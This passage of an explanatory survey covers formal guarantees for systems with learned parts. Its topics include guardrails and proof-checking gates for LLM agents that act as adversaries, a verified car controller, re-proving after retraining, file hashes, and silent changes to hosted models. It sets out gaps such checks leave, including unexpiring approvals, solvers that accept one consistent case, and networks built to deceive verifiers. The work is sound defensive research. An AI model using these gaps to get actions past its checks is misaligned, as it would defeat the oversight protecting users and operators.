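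These theorems assume that labels record the true source of each value, that nobody can alter stored notes, and that the gate displays exactly what it releases. They also treat everything approved at the gate as trusted. Jiang and colleagues use "trusted" to describe a value's origin and authorisation, not its correctness. Approvals don't expire, so if the user approves a plumber's account number for the payment tool, the agent may use it again next year, with any amount the user has ever typed or approved for that tool. The gate's operator may be a person or another language model. If it is a model, the one decision that can let an attack through still depends on a learned component.

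Approving individual values is awkward when safety depends on several actions together, such as payments under one budget. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to supply a formal proof with every tool call, showing that the call keeps the agreed rules in every case the tool's description allows. Software called the Airlock works out the statement to prove, checks the proof and only then makes the call. In their example, a travel agency's agent may spend up to €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent can divide the budget as it likes, without anyone setting a limit for each payment in advance.

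Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock and the tools' descriptions of the world. For example, the booking tool's description treats the booked amount as a cap that includes all fees. If the agent commits the full €2,000 and a hotel then adds a €30 charge, the family pays €2,030 even though every proof was correct.

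A model's judgement can become part of the rules, as it does with the hotel ratings. No formula determines whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties choose a model and a prompt when they sign, and agree to accept the model's rating. The theorem then guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the family will like it.

### An assumption about meaning

In all these proofs, the program checks the action that the model requests, regardless of what the model meant by it. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do not clearly distinguish the requested action from the intended one. Their agent must express each intended action as a structured request. Fixed code translates the request into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and the safety rules. They prove that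 every state the system reaches satisfies the rules, even if the model is an adversary.

The proof relies on an assumption called "structured intent fidelity", which Wu and colleagues never define exactly. They write that translating open-ended natural language into formal logic is an open research problem, and that they need the assumption to separate the model from the checker. In the proof, they use it to conclude that the real action does what the formula describes and has no other effects.

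The theorem needs the tool to carry out the structured request faithfully. This is the same kind of premise as a correct event record, and engineers can inspect and test the tool. The theorem doesn't need the request to express what the model intended, which nobody can check for an adversarial model because it has no reason to reveal its intentions. If the rules allow "pay the landlord €700" and the tool does exactly that, the payment follows the rules whatever the model was planning.

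The solver's check also needs care, because it looks for only one case in which the action and the rules are consistent. Suppose the budget is €100, the request pays €95, and the formula leaves the bank's fee open. The solver can choose a fee of zero and accept the request, but the bank may then charge €10. To prove safety, the solver would have to look for a fee that breaks the budget and accept the request only if there is none. Wu and colleagues turn the values in each request into constants, which avoids the problem only if the request and the recorded state determine everything that matters. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid it by requiring a proof for every case the tool's description allows.

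### Permitted actions and good actions

A critic could object that these theorems guarantee only that actions are permitted, while users want actions that are good for them. The same command to delete a file may be what the user asked for or a serious mistake. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out four properties that a secure action must have: the instruction comes from an authorised source, data flows only where permissions allow, the agent pursues a goal the user authorised, and each action serves that goal.

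The proofs above mostly concern sources and data flows. To check goals, a program would have to work out the purpose of the user's request and of the agent's actions. Siu and colleagues describe this with idealised functions and acknowledge that perfect implementations may not exist. A learned model could approximate these functions, but it would then need a contract of its own, which this approach was meant to avoid.

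So far we can prove only that a system takes permitted actions, because a program can record recipients, amounts and sources exactly and enforce rules about them, however capable or hostile the model is. David and colleagues claim only that their framework provides "effect-constrained execution", and say that it does not solve agent alignment. This guarantee is useful for the payment assistant, because no email can make it pay a stranger, and the user can check for duplicate rent payments in other ways. It is much less useful for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the harm comes from the text itself and there is no tool call to check.

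## Retraining or replacing the learned component

The payment assistant's proof still holds after any change of language model. The car needs a new proof for each new network that |c(x, y) + 2x − y| stays below 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre line. Most of the remaining work can be reused.

### What survives each change

The table shows which of the three lemmas the car's developers would have to prove again.

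| Change | System theorem | Conversion lemma | Proof about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| New architecture, same inputs and output | Keep | Keep | Repeat, perhaps with another verifier |
| New input scaling | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| Better sensor or wider road | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Worse sensor or gustier wind | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Controller with memory | Restate and repeat | Restate and repeat | Repeat |

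A better sensor needs no new proof because an error of at most 0.1 is also at most 0.25, which the old theorem covers. A worse sensor changes both the tolerance and the guard, so all three lemmas involve new numbers. We can avoid repeating the system theorem by making the sensor error a variable s from the start:

```lean
def MeetsContractFor (s : ℚ) (c : ℚ → ℚ → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, |x| ≤ 3 + s → |y| ≤ 3 + s →
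    |c x y + 2*x - y| < 2 - 3*s
```

The induction works as before, except that the sensor errors can contribute at most 3s instead of 0.75. A larger s makes the contract stricter in both its guard and its tolerance, so a network verified for an error of 0.3 also meets the contract for every smaller error. A team that expects to change suppliers could verify its network for 0.3 at the outset.

New input scaling usually requires a new conversion lemma and a new run of the verifier. Suppose the software divides readings by 4, which maps them onto the range −1 to 1, instead of adding 4 and dividing by 8. The guard becomes −0.8125 to 0.8125, and the network must keep |c + 8X − 4Y| below 1.25. If the developers keep the old weights and add a step that converts each new input X to the old input, (X + 1)/2, the complete component computes the same function of metres as before. In exact arithmetic,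 the old proof of the contract then still applies.

A controller with memory changes the contract's type, because the stored state becomes an extra input and output. Suppose the controller stores the average m of its past readings and returns y − 2x − 0.1m. The quantity in the contract is −0.1m, which is small enough only if m is between −12.5 and 12.5, so the controller doesn't meet a contract that covers every possible m. We have to add the condition that |m| is at most 3.25 and a guarantee that the updated average stays within that limit, and carry both through the induction. If the software clips m to within 3.25 of zero, the controller meets the relational form of the contract whatever readings came before, and a system theorem for that form applies unchanged.

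### Reusing part of the proof about the network

Retraining often changes a network only slightly, so much of the verifier's earlier work may still be useful. A verifier splits the problem into a tree of cases. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that starts from a modified version of the old tree when it checks the updated network, and chooses further splits according to how well each kind of split worked on the original network. The verifier still has to prove every case for the new weights.

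*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the network stays the same and the query changes. The verifier stores combinations of active and inactive neurons that it has found to be impossible. These remain impossible when the query is narrowed, and reusing them made the Marabou verifier up to 1.9 times as fast. This would help a team that checks the car's guard in small pieces, but we think it would not directly help with a worse sensor, which widens both the range of readings and the set of outputs that count as violations.

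A team can also leave some slack in the contract. If the old network's output stayed within 1.2, and the team proves that the new network's output never differs from it by more than 0.04 inside the guard, the new network stays within 1.24. This saves work only if bounding the difference is easier than verifying the contract directly.

### Moving to another kind of network

The car's system theorem covers any kind of controller, but whether anyone can discharge the contract for a particular kind depends on the available tools. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* sorts feed-forward networks into four classes, each contained in the one above it:

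| Class of network | Example of a neuron | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise Noetherian | Sigmoid | The VerSAILLE theory |
| Piecewise polynomial | x² | The VerSAILLE theory |
| Piecewise linear | Maximum of several inputs | The theory and the Mosaic procedure |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | The theory, Mosaic and the working software |

A function is Noetherian if it belongs to a finite family of smooth functions whose derivatives are polynomials in the inputs and the family's members. The sigmoid σ qualifies because its derivative is σ(1 − σ). The paper lists the safety question as decidable (some procedure always settles it) only for the polynomial class and the classes below it. A team that replaces its ReLU controller with a sigmoid one therefore keeps the proof about the physics but loses its method for checking the network.

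### Tying a proof to one file

A proof about one network may not hold for its replacement, so the change must not go unnoticed. Vehicle detects it with a *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. As Daggitt and colleagues explain, Vehicle stores the verifier's results together with the location and hash of every network and dataset it used. When Agda checks the car's proof, Vehicle compares hashes instead of running Marabou again. If somebody has retrained the network and saved it under the same name, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails.

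When somebody runs Agda, this check examines the network file that Vehicle finds on that computer. A car could still be running an older network. The car's own software could prevent this by computing the hash of the file it loads and refusing to start if the hash doesn't match the verified file's.

A hash identifies the file but not how a computer runs it. The same weights can give different outputs on another processor or with another numerical library. Szász and colleagues showed this with networks they built to deceive verifiers. Some software also rounds a network's weights to fewer bits while loading it, which leaves the file and its hash unchanged. A careful team would record the processor, library versions and number format next to the hash, and repeat the rounding analysis if any of them changed.

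### Models that a provider can change

If the component is a model on somebody else's servers, its users can't hash the model file to check whether it has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change while the service appears healthy: the weights, the code that splits text into tokens, the numerical precision, the inference software, caching, routing and hardware.

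OpenAI has offered a partial substitute for a hash, a field called `system_fingerprint` that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request repeatedly to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, even the four that included a date meant to fix the version. No single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies.

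A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in behaviour by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services and recording the probabilities of the reply's first token. In over four months they found 37 suspected changes, but none among OpenAI's 19 services. One of those 19 was a dated version of GPT-4o that returned 129 fingerprints in the later survey, so many of the fingerprints may reflect harmless differences between servers. But the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed small changes, and a small change is enough to break a contract that must hold for every input.

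Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. A user therefore can't find out what a hosting company runs by downloading and hashing the public weights. Two of the companies declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

Cryptographic attestation would come closer to a real hash. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, which signs each reply with a key tied to the exact weights and settings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, this would reveal any change of configuration, but the provider has to cooperate, and the infrastructure doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. Until it does, a system that depends on a hosted model is better served by checking or filtering every output, or by a proof that covers all outputs, because these don't depend on which model replies.

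### Publishing the contract before training

So far one team has both written the contract and trained the network. A car maker could instead publish the contract and invite suppliers to build controllers that meet it. The maker would prove the system theorem once. Each supplier would choose its own architecture and input scaling, and prove the other two lemmas for its own network.

*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (Bagheri, 2026) applies this idea to a harder case, in which one network passes an intermediate result to another as a list of numbers. The protocols specify in advance what the numbers mean, which messages are valid, and what the receiving network must be able to do with them. If every sender produces only valid messages and every receiver handles every valid message correctly, any sender works with any receiver.

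His experiments show why the meaning of the messages has to be part of the contract. Eight small networks solved a retrieval task perfectly. They could use each other's messages with 100% accuracy when training had included a shared meaning for the messages, but with only about 36% accuracy when it had not. In another experiment, the messages carried four pieces of information, but the protocol specified only three. Receivers recovered the specified pieces 95% of the time and the fourth 26% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Each network could still read all four pieces in its own messages.

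A system can also include networks trained later. Ten image networks of one architecture exchanged messages with ten of a newer architecture, and the average results in both directions met a criterion set beforehand. But the networks aren't interchangeable. In a separate test that gave each architecture the other's messages, one did worse than with its own messages and the other did better.

Bagheri tested messages that the networks produced. He does not claim that any of the networks is correct for every valid message, which a system theorem would need, and he notes that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a message is valid. The car's contract avoids this difficulty because it concerns metres and velocities, so a verifier can check the whole guard. Publishing a contract first is most useful when several organisations must work separately or when the component doesn't exist yet,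 but each supplier still needs a proof that its component meets the contract if the system theorem is to apply.

### Properties that hold for all weights

If the architecture guarantees the contract whatever its weights, retraining requires no new proof. The output filter for the car already works this way. Developers can also build the limit into the network by making its last step return

y − 2x + 1.2 × tanh(z),

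where z is whatever the earlier layers compute. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the output stays within 1.2 of the ideal formula. Because tanh is smooth, training can adjust the network with the limit in place, whereas a hard filter gives the training process no signal about outputs beyond its limits.

In *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, Sargsyan (2026) proves a different kind of property for all weights. His networks draw paths from sequences of instructions, such as one loop around each of two obstacles. A small network draws the segment for each instruction, and ordinary code joins the segments, so the path for a combined sequence is always the path for its first part followed by the path for the rest. The proof, which he checked in Cubical Agda, is short because the joining step involves no learning.

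Sargsyan's guarantee requires a restricted architecture. When two different sequences mean the same thing, for example because the order of two instructions doesn't matter, their paths should be equivalent. Sargsyan proves that softmax attention, the kind language models use, cannot satisfy both this requirement and the joining rule, whatever its weights. The guarantee also covers only how segments combine, so retraining could still produce badly drawn segments and make the paths worse.

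Building the required property into the component works best when the component is retrained often, perhaps on the device itself, and the designer can write down the permitted outputs. Verifying each network separately leaves the designer free to choose the architecture, and suits a component that changes a few times a year and is small enough for a verifier to check. Developers can also combine the approaches, since a supplier may design a component to meet a published contract by construction.

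### When a shared contract is wrong

Reuse also spreads mistakes. Suppose a supplier sells one controller for 40 car models, and a bug in the verifier hid the controller's violation of the contract. The 40 system theorems remain valid, but they don't apply to the cars on the road, because each theorem assumes that the controller meets the contract. For the same reason, the 40 proofs provide no evidence that it does.

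Sharing a controller changes how the risk is distributed. If 40 separately verified controllers each have a 1% chance of breaking their contracts, and the errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one does, but almost no chance that all do. With one shared controller, there is a 1% chance that all 40 models lose their guarantee at once. The expected number of affected models is 0.4 either way. But sharing also lets the 40 manufacturers pool their money for checking the one contract, and a single correction can be applied to all 40 models.

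A controller can also meet its contract and still be unsafe in a particular buyer's cars. If one of the 40 models has a sensor error of 0.3, that car may leave the road even though the controller does what the contract requires. Bagheri warns of a similar danger with his protocols, that people will rely on claims of compatibility outside the tested conditions. Each manufacturer therefore has to check that its sensor, and the wind and roads its cars will face, satisfy the assumptions of the theorem it uses.

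If the supplier can correct the controller by retraining it to meet the original contract, the system theorems still hold and each car needs only the new network. If the supplier has to loosen the contract, every manufacturer must recheck its system theorem. For example, if the controller can guarantee only a tolerance of 1.4 over the same readings, the general version of the theorem still covers cars with a sensor error of at most 0.2, but not those with an error of 0.25.
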